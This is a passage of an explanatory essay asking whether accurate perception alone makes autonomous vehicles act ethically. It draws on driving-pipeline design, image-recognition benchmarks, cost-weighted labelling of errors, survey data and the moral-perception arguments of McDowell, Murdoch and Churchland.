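# Whether accurate perception is sufficient for ethical action by autonomous systems

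## What the question asks

Autonomous systems are machines, such as driverless cars, drones and delivery robots, that operate for long stretches without a person directing each move. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes the field's main concern as building autonomous systems that uphold the values of the society around them. One question in the field is whether accurate perception would be enough for this. Would a car that correctly recognised everything around it therefore do the right thing, or would it also need a model of how situations relate to one another? The question matters in practice now that machines recognise many kinds of object about as well as people do.

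In an invented case, a driverless car is travelling at 40 km/h along a residential street with parked vehicles on both sides. A ball rolls out from behind a van about 40 metres ahead and crosses the lane. The car's software correctly labels every visible object, including the ball, the van, the kerbs and a distant cyclist. No child is visible. A careful human driver would slow down anyway, because a child might run after the ball.

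Slowing down makes a large difference here. Suppose a child runs out 8 metres in front of the car, and the car takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 40 km/h, it hits the child at about 23 km/h. If it had already slowed to 20 km/h, it would stop in a little over 3 metres. The outcome therefore depends mostly on what the car does before there is any child to detect.

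### The ball in the driving pipeline

Engineers commonly divide automated driving into four steps, known as the driving pipeline: perceiving, predicting, planning and executing. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls the last step "control" and defines perception narrowly, as identifying the elements in the environment and determining their states. This means detecting, labelling and locating what is in the scene now.

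"Scene" is a technical term. Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues define it in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* as the snapshot that perception passes to planning, which covers the surroundings, the things that move in them, the relationships among all these, and the car's own state and abilities. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines it very similarly.

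In the example, the perceiving step lists a ball about 20 centimetres across moving at 2 metres per second, a stationary van and an empty lane. A good list also records that the van blocks the view of the pavement behind it, since Ulbrich and colleagues count the field of view and its gaps as part of the scene. The predicting step extends the path of each object on the list. The ball will be across the lane in about two seconds, and the car needs more than three to get there. No child is on the list, so the step predicts no path for one. The planning step compares possible paths and speeds, finds that the lane will be clear, and keeps the car at 40 km/h. The executing step turns that plan into steering and throttle, and no part of the system has malfunctioned.

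"Slow down, a child may follow" has to enter somewhere, and engineers could put it in several places:

- The predicting step could assume a possible pedestrian in the area behind the van, and raise the probability when a ball comes out of it.
- The planning step could contain a rule about balls. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) proposes a design of this type, in which a trained vision system labels the items in the image and separate common-sense rules compute a driving decision from the labels and positions.
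- A network trained on a great deal of human driving could pick up the habit of slowing for balls, without anybody writing a rule.
- The company could simply set a low speed for every street with parked vans, ball or no ball.

In each case, a person or a training process has connected this moment to others, such as earlier times when a child followed a ball. None of the labels contains that connection. Yu and colleagues use the same example and reach a similar view. They treat the inference from ball to child as a matter of internal knowledge about the world and place it at the most demanding of their three levels of driving.

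In *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem*, Adams quotes a 2012 remark that artificial intelligence could not yet infer that a child might follow a ball into the road. Adams replies that it now can, and that programming the response is harder than anticipating the child. This seems right. A car that slowed to walking pace for every ball, leaf and paper bag would be useless as transport, and drivers behind might run into it. Someone still has to decide how much delay a small chance of a child justifies, and better sensors won't settle that.

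Current systems don't cleanly separate the four steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into objects and other signals, and a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text). Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route even though the lanes may be clear. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 merges the steps further. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, it takes in two seconds of video from each of four cameras, along with text commands and the car's recent motion, and produces written reasoning and a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds.

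Inference can also do part of the perceiving. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, used common-sense reasoning to correct traffic-light colours and obstacles that a vision model had got wrong. The pipeline is therefore best taken as a list of jobs, which one network may do together, and looking for the perception module won't show where perception ends. "Perception" needs a definition, and the answer to the question depends on which definition one picks.

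### The sufficiency thesis

A necessary condition is one without which a result can't occur, and a sufficient condition guarantees the result by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life. They aren't sufficient, because a person with plenty of both can still starve. Hardly anyone disputes that a car on a public road needs fairly accurate perception, since a car that can't detect pedestrians can't reliably avoid them. The dispute is over whether accurate perception is enough to guarantee that the car acts ethically.

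The sufficiency thesis is that a system will act ethically if it perceives accurately and has ordinary competence at control. Ethical action here means behaviour that is morally right or permissible, whether or not the system is a moral agent. Competence at control must mean only the ability to steer, accelerate and brake so as to follow a chosen path. If it also included choosing the right path, the thesis would be true, but not because of accurate perception.

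A single case of accurate perception followed by wrong action refutes the strict thesis. Engineers may care more about a weaker claim, that better perception would remove most of the harm. That claim depends on evidence about what goes wrong on roads. Yu and colleagues are sceptical of it, arguing that insufficient reasoning, more than sensory accuracy, increasingly limits driving systems, though they add that perception isn't fully solved. Their argument probably deserves somewhat less weight because part of the evidence dates from 2020 and the survey recommends a particular remedy, putting language models at the core of the driving system.

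The plausibility of the strict thesis depends on what "perception" covers. If it covers only object labels and positions, the ball case is a counterexample, because every label was right and the car still reached the van at 40 km/h. Replying that no competent company would ship such a car concedes the point, because the company would add something other than labels.

Suppose instead that perceiving means understanding the scene, including what people intend and what is likely to happen next. A car that perceives accurately would then predict that a child may follow. This makes the thesis much more plausible, partly because "perception" now includes prediction. But understanding doesn't guarantee care. A driver who is late for work can keep going despite understanding that a child might run out. A delivery company could make a car do the same by setting the penalty for delay high enough.

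Ulbrich and colleagues mark this gap in their own vocabulary, by separating the scene from the situation. On their definition a situation is everything a vehicle should consider in choosing its behaviour at a given moment, and engineers get it from the scene by selecting and adding information according to goals and values. Their example is a bicycle on a separate lane beside the car. If the car is going straight on, the bicycle may be irrelevant; if the car is turning right across the bicycle lane, it is very relevant. The scene is identical in both cases. They also note that a playing child at the roadside matters more than a plastic bag blowing about, and this is a judgement of value that somebody has to supply. (The word "situation" also has a slightly wider use: the circumstances in which an agent must act, including facts that no sensor shows at that moment. Whether a child is standing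 behind the van is part of the situation in this sense.)

The most generous reading takes "perception" to mean moral perception, which is seeing what matters morally in a situation or what it calls for. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, distinguishes seeing a deed that is wrong, which a dog can do, from seeing its wrongness. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes a kind person's sensitivity to what situations require as "a sort of perceptual capacity", and uses this idea to build the main philosophical case for sufficiency. If a car could register that the ball calls for slowing down, and its brakes worked, little else could go wrong.

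But this version requires a great deal of the car. In Audi's example, an onlooker watches one person slash the tyres of another's car. To see that this is wrong, the onlooker has to know whose car it is and understand, at least roughly, what destroying someone's property means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* also states the field's central thesis modestly: sensory experience directly justifies *some* moral beliefs, and background knowledge can overturn or alter what an observer seems to see. None of this implies that a system with excellent object recognition has moral perception, or is close to having it. It's also hard to see how anyone would test a car for moral perception except by checking whether it acts well, and then the perception could hardly be independent evidence that it will.

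Someone could wrongly cite recognition scores, which measure perception in the narrow sense, to support a conclusion that is credible only for moral perception.

### Relations between situations

The rival view is that a system must also model how situations are related. Situations can be related by likeness, by history and consequence, or by belonging to a large set of encounters governed by one policy.

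Situations are alike when they share the features relevant to what one should do, even if they look different. A car that slows for a ball should also slow for a kite dragging across the road, since a child may be chasing either. It need not slow for a balloon drifting down a motorway, even if the balloon looks like a ball.

History and consequence connect a situation to its causes and possible effects. For example, a ball in the road was probably in somebody's hands a few seconds ago, and that person may come to fetch it.

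Membership in a set matters because a driverless car's software follows a policy, a standing way of responding that every car in the fleet shares. A speed that is very unlikely to injure anyone at one parked van may be nearly certain to injure someone within a year if the whole fleet uses it at every van. The trade group NetChoice puts Waymo's service at more than 500,000 paid rides a week. If each ride passed ten such vans, and one pass in ten million ended in an injury (both figures are made up), someone would be injured about every two weeks.

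The relations overlap in practice. The expectation that a child will follow this ball comes from experience with other balls, so a judgement about consequences depends on a judgement about likeness. The rival view also does not require anyone to write the relations down as explicit rules. A trained network might learn them, though experiments would have to show whether it does so reliably.

### Action and agency

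The philosopher James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes four kinds of ethical machine, which gives a way to answer the objection that a car can't act ethically because it has no conscience and no idea what a child is. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that helps its owner keep appointments. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design, like the device that warns pilots when the ground is close. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, decide what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about things), as normal adult humans do.

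Every driverless car is an ethical impact agent. If its engineers gave it a rule to slow for balls, it is also an implicit ethical agent. A car that weighed a possible injury to a child against a passenger's delay, and could do the same in cases its engineers never listed, would be at least partway to being an explicit one. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be one of degree, which fits trained networks fairly well, since they often contain no identifiable rule.

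In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn doubts that impact agents and implicit agents are agents, because their moral qualities come entirely from their users or designers. Misselhorn also cites the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who treat autonomy and ethical sensitivity as separate scales. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and little or no ethical sensitivity, while a child safety lock has some sensitivity and no autonomy. A car with perfect object labels and nothing else would belong with the autopilot.

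The sufficiency thesis is mainly about action, such as whether the car slows for the child. A modest standard for action is what a careful and competent driver would do. Waymo (2026) developed a model of such a driver with the Dutch university TU Delft and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. According to Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, the model includes the driver's uncertainty about what other people intend and a readiness for something to go wrong, so the benchmark includes anticipation. But it covers only collision avoidance, and driving ethically involves more than that.

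Agency is still relevant in one respect. Moor wanted explicit ethical agents because built-in reflexes suit fixed situations, and streets are not fixed. In a 2009 version of the paper, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor called the lack of common-sense knowledge probably the most serious objection to the project. Charisi and colleagues made a similar point in 2017, writing that a machine has no common sense unless someone programs it in. Models trained on large amounts of text and images have since weakened that objection considerably, as Waymo's example of the burning vehicle suggests. Acting well across many different streets may still take some of the abilities Moor assigned to explicit agents, even if it takes no consciousness. Moor compares the case to chess, where a program needs adequate information and must process it well, but can play good moves without being aware of anything.

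## How well machines recognise things, and what accuracy leaves out

A driving program needs adequate information, much of which starts out as labels for parts of an image, such as "cyclist" or "stop sign". The labels come from a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, usually with a probability for each. In some domains, classifiers have matched or beaten people for more than a decade. How far these results apply to driving depends on what the tests measured and which people took them.

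### The contests that machines won

Traffic signs were an early case of accurate machine recognition. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) extracted 51,840 images of road signs, in 43 classes, from about ten hours of video of daytime driving in Germany. They held back 12,630 images as a test set and made sure that no physical sign appeared in both the training and test sets. A committee of convolutional neural networks, which learn visual features directly from pixels, won their contest by labelling 99.46% of the test images correctly.

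To measure human accuracy, the researchers gave 32 people about 400 images each, with enlarged and contrast-enhanced copies, and asked them to click on the right class. They averaged 98.84%. Some of the 32 may have been given harder images, so the researchers also tested eight people on the same 500 images and had the best of them label all 12,630 over several sessions. That person scored 99.22%. The networks made about 68 mistakes, the best individual about 99, and the group of 32 about 147. The leaderboard of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, GTSRB's *Results*, lists a later network at 99.71%, or about 37 mistakes.

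ImageNet's annual contest used 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to kitchen tools, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's error rate on this measure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification track.

"Human level" on the ImageNet test usually meant an error rate of 5.1%, which was the result of one well-prepared annotator. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that this person practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, choosing five categories for each from a list of 1,000 with 13 sample pictures per category. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong.

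In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result to beat the annotator's 5.1%. The difference of 0.16 percentage points is well within the sampling error of a score from 1,500 images, which is about one point either way. By 2017 the error had fallen to 2.25%, and networks had almost certainly passed this annotator.

People and machines made different kinds of mistakes, though. Of the annotator's mistakes, 37% were failures to tell similar species or breeds apart, and another 24% came from not knowing that a category existed. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, rarely mixed up breeds, but about a fifth of its errors involved objects that were small or thin in the image, such as an ant on a stem. The annotator made no mistakes of that type. For driving, missing small objects matters more than confusing dog breeds, because drivers quite often need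 to spot something small and far away. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result didn't show machine vision to be better in general, since programs still made obvious errors with everyday objects.

### Road scenes and spatial relations in 2026

Newer comparisons mostly involve general models that take images or video and answer questions in words. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 4,303 questions about clips from six cameras around a car. An AI model drafted the questions and people removed the faulty ones. Humans scored 88.5 out of 100, and the best of 23 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2026, scored 80.1. The gap was small on what the car should do next (95.9 against 94.0), larger on how things were moving (86.7 against 68.9), and larger still on keeping track of a particular object (90.1 against 61.2).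 The paper doesn't describe how the researchers obtained the human score, so the overall gap of eight points deserves some caution, but the gap of nearly 30 on tracking is probably real.

All five models built specifically for driving or robotics scored above 94 on the planning questions but only 28 to 34 on motion. Their planning scores barely changed when they were given only the front camera. Apparently a model can usually pick the right manoeuvre from general driving habits without following what the traffic around it is doing, so good answers about action don't prove good perception. In a driving simulator, the specialist models that answered better generally drove more safely too. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 was the exception. Its training to plan paths had improved its predicted actions but made its answers worse.

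Human baselines can also depend on how the test is presented. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), the best model scored 57% and people scored 62.5%. But the top human score was 65% when people watched the frames as a short animation and 56% when they saw them in a collage, a bigger difference than the one between people and the best model.

Most of the evidence suggests that people judge spatial relations better than machines do. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, tested models on 125 types of on-screen puzzle, which the player solves by clicking and dragging. People solved 94.1% and GPT-6 Astra, the best model, solved 74.1%. For relations such as what hides what, what supports what and what another person can see, the figures were 97.3% and 72.0%. Whether a parked van hides the pavement from a driver is a question of this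 type. The researchers kept only puzzles that people find easy, which almost guarantees a high human score but doesn't explain why the best model failed about a quarter of them. The strongest models failed mostly because they misread the screen.

The gap between people and models was at least as large in two other tests. In *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), which tests predictions of spatial changes, people scored 87.2% and the best model 58.0%. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people scored 87.8% and the best model 61.0%. The best model in each test was older than GPT-6 Astra, so the gaps may have narrowed since.

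Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *FlowBench*. They showed models and people a picture, described a movement of one object, and asked about the scene afterwards, for example whether something would now be out of sight. On photographs of real tabletops, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% and people scored 77.2%. In simulated rooms it scored 60.2% and people scored 64.2%, but the human figure rests on only 120 answers, so the four-point difference means little. After training on similar questions, a small open model rose from 46.9% to 76.3% in the simulated rooms, well above the human score, so the spatial gap may not last.

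All of these tests used general models working from pictures. A car like Waymo's also measures distances with lidar and radar, so the scores don't apply to it directly. Machines seem to label familiar objects about as well as people do, or better. But perception in the narrow sense also includes locating things, and the public evidence on that is more mixed.

### What the figure measures

Recognition accuracy is the share of items in a stated test set that a system labels correctly. People tend to quote the number without naming the test set, even though the result depends heavily on it.

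A test set has fixed categories. Stallkamp and colleagues started with 70 classes of sign and dropped those for which they had filmed fewer than nine usable signs, which left 43. That was reasonable for a contest, but it removed the rare signs, and a network with 43 possible answers will assign one of them to any sign, even one that fits none of them. The contest also used images cropped around each sign, so a person had already found the sign and the networks only had to classify it.

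ImageNet also lacks some categories. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that labelled a chinchilla as a hamster because ImageNet has a category for hamsters but none for chinchillas. About 14% of the errors examined in the paper were of this kind. On a road, the missing category might be a sofa or a person in a carnival costume.

A test set also has a fixed mix of places, seasons, light and cameras. The German team filmed by day in March, October and November, so the 99.46% figure applies to German signs in daylight in those months. Even within that range, a single physical sign caused more than 15% of the winning networks' errors. It was a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, and in about half of its pictures strong light had washed out the yellow centre. People generally have no trouble with this sign, because no other has its shape.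 A car driving past would take several pictures of it, but many would be washed out in the same way.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) describes the usual way to measure its effect, which is to train a model once, then score it on the standard test set and on a second one whose labels people have checked. A robust model should score about equally well on both. People score about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a later test set that replicates the original. Models trained on ImageNet lose 11 to 14% of accuracy on ImageNetV2, according to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024). That paper attributes much of the loss to the scoring method, because more of the images in ImageNetV2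 show several objects that each have a valid label, and the standard test accepts only one label per image.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found a related problem in the original test. When they collected better labels for the same images, recent models' gains were substantially smaller. Some of the apparent progress probably came from models getting better at guessing what ImageNet's labellers would write. A company that takes its cars to a new city shouldn't expect an old accuracy figure to hold there, and it can't tell from that figure alone how much accuracy will change.

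Accuracy also counts every error the same. Suppose two systems each label 10,000 objects, 100 of which are pedestrians. One system mistakes 100 trees for lamp posts, and the other misses all 100 pedestrians. If they make no other errors, both are 99% accurate. The sign contest deliberately scored errors this way, so reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 would lower a program's score no more than confusing the winding road sign with the deer sign.

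Vasudevan and colleagues tried to grade errors by severity. A panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one strong model made on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. They decided that 298 were not clear mistakes, which raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%. They classed about 41% of the remaining 378 as major, such as labelling a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing two breeds of large white dog was minor. An error counted as major if it was obvious to a person, whether or not it could cause harm. Grading errors by harm requires knowing what the label is for. For a self-driving car, one approach is to score perception by its effect on the car's plan.

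### Choosing the label that costs least

If errors differ in weight, then picking the most probable label isn't clearly the best way to turn probabilities into labels. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, worked this out for semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel in an image a label such as road, person or building. They had fatal crashes in mind, most of which they link in some way to poor perception. For each pixel a network produces a probability for each class, and a decision rule then selects one class. The usual rule selects the most probable. A cost-based rule selects the label with the lowest expected cost:

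*Expected cost of a label = the sum, over all classes, of the probability of that class × the cost of giving this label if that class is the truth.*

A cost matrix lists the penalty for each kind of error, with a row for each label the system might give and a column for each possible true class. Correct labels have a penalty of zero. Only the ratios between penalties matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no decision.

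In an invented example, a network gives a patch of an image a 90% probability of being road and 10% of being a person. A false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed person as 20.

| Label given | Cost if it is road (90%) | Cost if it is a person (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Road" | 0 | 20 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 |
| "Person" | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

The most probable label is "road", but the rule that minimises the expected penalty selects "person", because the expected penalty is 0.9 for "person" and 2.0 for "road". With these penalties, it selects "person" whenever the probability of a person is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If the penalty for missing a person were only nine times the penalty for a false alarm, the two labels would tie in this example.

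An engineer who always picks the most probable label is still making an ethical choice. If every error has a loss of 1, a label's expected loss is the probability that it's wrong, which is lowest for the most probable label. Picking that label therefore amounts to treating a missed person as no worse than a false alarm on an empty road. This valuation is the default, though hardly anyone would defend it. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues call it "robotistic".

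They also tested how much the choice of cost matrix matters by changing only the matrix and keeping the same trained network and street photographs. An "altruistic" matrix heavily penalised overlooking other road users, especially people. An "egoistic" one put the passenger's safety and comfort first, so it penalised overlooking a building much more than overlooking a person. The results below are for the area of the image where the road usually lies.

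| Cost matrix | Share of person pixels found (recall) | Share of "person" labels that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% |
| Equal costs | 94.98% | 89.87% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% |

With the altruistic cost matrix, the system identified nearly every person pixel, but more than half of the pixels it labelled "person" were something else. A car acting on those labels would keep braking unnecessarily. With the egoistic matrix, the system missed three person pixels in ten. The researchers invented both matrices as rough extremes, and a real company would presumably choose something in between. The network's probabilities were identical in all three cases, and no further fact about the street would have shown which balance of errors was right, so setting up this kind of perception system already involves a value choice.

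A different design could move the value choice from the perceiving step to the planning step, but would not remove it. The perceiving step could pass on its probabilities without turning them into labels, and the planner could weigh the consequences. This is arguably a better design, because the planner has information about how fast the car is going and what braking would involve.

A better defence of the sufficiency thesis is that costs matter only under uncertainty. This is correct. If a network always gave the right class 100% probability, every cost matrix would produce the same labels, so none would be needed. But real networks are far from perfect at labelling the people who matter most here. In the 2019 experiment, every person the network confused with something else was partly hidden, for example behind a car or around a corner. No choice of costs could help the network detect the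 child behind the van, who occupies no pixels.

### What the public would favour

Moral theory doesn't settle how heavily to weight each kind of recognition error. The German ethics commission on automated driving held that protecting individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues suggest that, read strictly, this could mean a cost function that never allows the system to mistake a human for anything else. But a network rarely puts the probability of a person at exactly zero, so a car with that rule would detect people everywhere and could hardly move. Someone therefore has to choose a finite ratio for how much worse it is to miss a person than to raise a false alarm. A consequentialist would choose by comparing the results of different ratios, but would first need a view of how much delay or how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid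 missing one pedestrian.

Another option is to ask the people who will share the road with the cars. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey, run from June 2019 to November 2020, in which 520 people gave 5,045 answers. Each question showed a street scene with one object highlighted and asked how serious it would be if the car mistook it for something else. The scale ran from 1, as serious as confusing a car with a bus, to a million times as serious. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to answer as a passenger in the car or as someone outside it.

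Participants rated some errors as far more serious than others. Those answering from an outside perspective rated mistaking a person for drivable road at about 320,000 on average, while those answering as passengers rated it at about 55,000. Women rated it at roughly 450,000 and men at 40,000. Statistical tests on the full sets of ratings indicated that both differences were unlikely to be due to chance. Both were small compared with the gap between the participants' average ratings and the default, which treats all errors as equally serious.

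The researchers then put the average costs into a segmentation network and counted the people it overlooked within braking distance at 50 km/h. A person counted as overlooked if the network found no more than half of their pixels. The network overlooked 745 people with equal costs, 534 with the passengers' costs and 607 with the outsiders' costs. The outsiders' costs reduced the number less, even though the outsiders had rated missed people as more serious. This is probably because they had also put higher costs on seeing people who weren't there, and only the ratios between costs affect the result. The passengers' costs lowered the precision of "person" labels from 88.2% to 85.0%, which seems a small loss given that the network overlooked 211 fewer people.

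The survey is good evidence that the default is out of line with what people want, but much weaker evidence of what the right numbers are. The participants were volunteers, perhaps with an unusual interest in the subject, and on average they rated the task as challenging. Some wrote that they had struggled with the sliders, or had only developed a feel for the ratings as they went. Few people have practice deciding whether one error is 10,000 or 100,000 times as bad as another. The experiment also covered only one network, which used camera images without the lidar and radar that might detect a pedestrian the camera system missed. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues neither recommend nor advise against using the numbers in real cars.

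Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle what is fair. If most respondents were regular passengers, they might prefer cars that brake suddenly less often, even at some extra risk to pedestrians. Pedestrians would bear that risk without having agreed to it, and majority support wouldn't obviously make it acceptable.

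## The argument that seeing rightly is enough

A defender of the sufficiency thesis can reply that it is a mistake to focus on labels and the penalties for getting them wrong. A good person sees that someone needs help and helps, without first listing the objects in the street and looking up what each is worth. The philosophers John McDowell, Iris Murdoch and Paul Churchland each developed a version of this idea, and Churchland's is about neural networks.

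### McDowell's argument

McDowell starts from an ordinary kind person and argues roughly as follows:

1. A virtuous person is reliably sensitive to what situations require. A kind person acts kindly when the situation calls for it, and does so for that reason, not from blind habit.
2. This sensitivity is a kind of perception. Because it is reliable, what it delivers is knowledge of what each situation calls for.
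3. No set of rules can capture it. However carefully someone drafts a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong.
4. It fully explains the right act. Someone who needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, would not be acting from kindness.

If all four premises hold, virtue simply is this sensitivity, and anyone who sees clearly what a situation requires will do it.

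The first premise is demanding. If kindness were only a tendency to spare people's feelings, it would sometimes lead to wrong acts, because one person's right can matter more than the fact that respecting it will upset someone else. A kind person therefore has to notice rights as well as feelings, and to tell which matters more in the situation. McDowell extends this to all the virtues and concludes that they are a single ability. If he is right, engineers couldn't make a car act ethically by adding a distress detector to its other detectors, because the car would have to register what the whole situation requires.

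McDowell supports the third premise with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that this is the same thing as before. Everything up to 1,000 fits "add 2", but it also fits a rule that changes at 1,000. McDowell thinks teachers are right to expect 1,002, but that their confidence rests on a shared human nature and way of life, including a shared sense of what is similar to what. Moral teaching works in the same way. A teacher shows a few cases and comments on each, and this changes the pupil's sensitivity to similarities between situations.

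So McDowell's perceiver already grasps one of the relations that the rival view emphasises, likeness between situations. McDowell's quarrel is with explicit rules.

The third premise doesn't rule out machines either, even though a trained network is in one sense a code, a long list of numbers that a computer applies mechanically. McDowell denies only that anyone could state a moral outlook in universal principles, and he allows that a physiological mechanism might underlie what people do. The example of the pupil is still a useful warning for engineers, because a network's behaviour on every test so far is compatible with many different ways of behaving in new cases, and a network doesn't share human nature or a human upbringing. Engineers need some other basis for confidence in it, which in practice is mostly more testing.

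### Murdoch's mother-in-law

McDowell's view owes a good deal to the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch. Her best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* describes, is about a mother-in-law, M, and her daughter-in-law, D. M thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds D brusque, sometimes rude and tiresomely juvenile, but hides this and treats her well. Murdoch then supposes that D moves away or dies, so that M can no longer do anything that affects her. M comes to suspect herself of jealousy and snobbery and tries to look at D again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and delightfully youthful, and Murdoch stipulates that this view is accurate.

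Murdoch calls what M does "attention", a term she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil and described as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". She was arguing against the view, common among British philosophers in the 1950s, that everyone faces the same facts and morality consists in choosing how to act on them. Murdoch thought that people choose only within the world they can see, and that how they see it depends on years of earlier attention, fantasy and habit. Sometimes a person sees a situation so clearly that they have nothing left to deliberate about.

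The example is awkward support for the sufficiency thesis, though, because M treated D well even in the years when she saw her unfairly. Murdoch designed the case this way to show that a person's inner life matters morally even when behaviour doesn't change. But the sufficiency thesis is about behaviour, and M's case suggests that good manners and self-control can produce good behaviour without clear sight. Murdoch also didn't think accuracy was enough, since learning more facts about a person, such as that they like chocolate or fear snakes, isn't yet just or loving attention.

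### Churchland's trained networks

M had to work at seeing D differently, and nobody gave her a rule for doing it. Churchland, in *Rules*, tries to explain how a brain could hold moral knowledge without rules. Part of the evidence is that an adult chimpanzee may scold a juvenile for stealing food from an infant, and even return the food, though chimpanzees have no language to state a rule in. Churchland also describes an aunt who lost all use of language after a stroke but could still drive, shop, comfort crying children and share out pastries fairly. This is only one family's recollection, and a brain could perhaps store something like a rule without words. But the aunt's case does suggest that acting well doesn't depend on being able to say what the rules are.

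A further argument is that brains are too slow to rely on a huge library of rules. Brain processes repeat at most about 100 times a second, so nobody could search such a library quickly enough to play basketball or handle a quarrel. This argument applies only to brains. By Churchland's own account, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by applying rules at enormous speed. A car's computer is also fast, so if rules are wrong for cars, the reason must be something other than speed.

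Churchland's alternative is pattern recognition, which the paper illustrates with a small network that identifies emotions from faces. Its input layer has 4,096 cells, each holding the brightness of one point in the image. Every input cell connects to each of 80 cells in a middle layer, making 327,680 connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the signal passing through it.

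*Total signal reaching a middle cell = the sum, over all 4,096 input cells, of brightness × connection weight.*

The 80 middle cells then pass their activity through another set of weighted connections to five output cells, one for each emotion. Training adjusts the weights until a happy face activates the "happy" cell, a sad face the "sad" cell, and so on, without any code about mouths or eyebrows.

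Most of the sorting happens in the middle layer, whose 80 activity levels can serve as coordinates that place each face in an 80-dimensional space. After training, happy faces tend to lie close together and far from angry ones. This arrangement is a similarity space, because the distance between two points indicates how similarly the network responds to the two faces. The middle of each cluster works as a prototype, or learned typical case, and the network in effect classifies a new face by its nearest prototype. It discards most of the information in the image and keeps what distinguishes the five emotions.

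Reading five emotions falls far short of moral judgement, though other researchers, including Marcello Guarini, have trained networks on simple moral cases. Churchland proposes that brains handle social life in the same way on a far larger scale. For example, when a person sees someone take a purse from a stranger's bag, the scene activates the prototype for theft. Further trained connections turn that interpretation into action, such as shouting for help.

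Prototypes are useful because they contain more than the present scene shows. According to Churchland, a prototype includes how things of that kind usually relate to other things, how they tend to unfold and what can control them. A network's good prototype for a ball rolling into a street would include the expectation that a child might follow. This is probably the most persuasive version of the argument from seeing, but accepting it means accepting most of what the rival view claims. Churchland's perceiver has a model of which situations are alike and what usually follows from them, although training has stored that model in connection weights and nobody has written it down.

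Churchland also gives an example in which this skill goes wrong. At lunchtime in a primary school, a pupil sees Johnny quietly take a banana from the bag next to Michael. The pupil takes this for theft and tells Johnny off in front of the class. But Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier, in which case Johnny has now been wronged twice. The pupil saw accurately, and theft was the most likely explanation of what was visible. Looking more closely at the bag wouldn't have helped, because the pupil needed to know what had happened that morning.

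### Seeing, inferring and judging

If the pupil saw a hand and a banana and then inferred that this was theft, perception supplied only the facts and reasoning supplied the moral judgment, which would put McDowell's second premise in doubt. Robert Audi has defended the premise by arguing that perception has layers. People see a tree by seeing its colours and shapes, and they can see a wrong by seeing the features that make it wrong. Suppose families of equal need are queuing for food, and an aid worker hands the largest box to the smallest family. On Audi's account, an onlooker has a felt sense of injustice integrated with the sight of the boxes, and doesn't have to reason from any premise.

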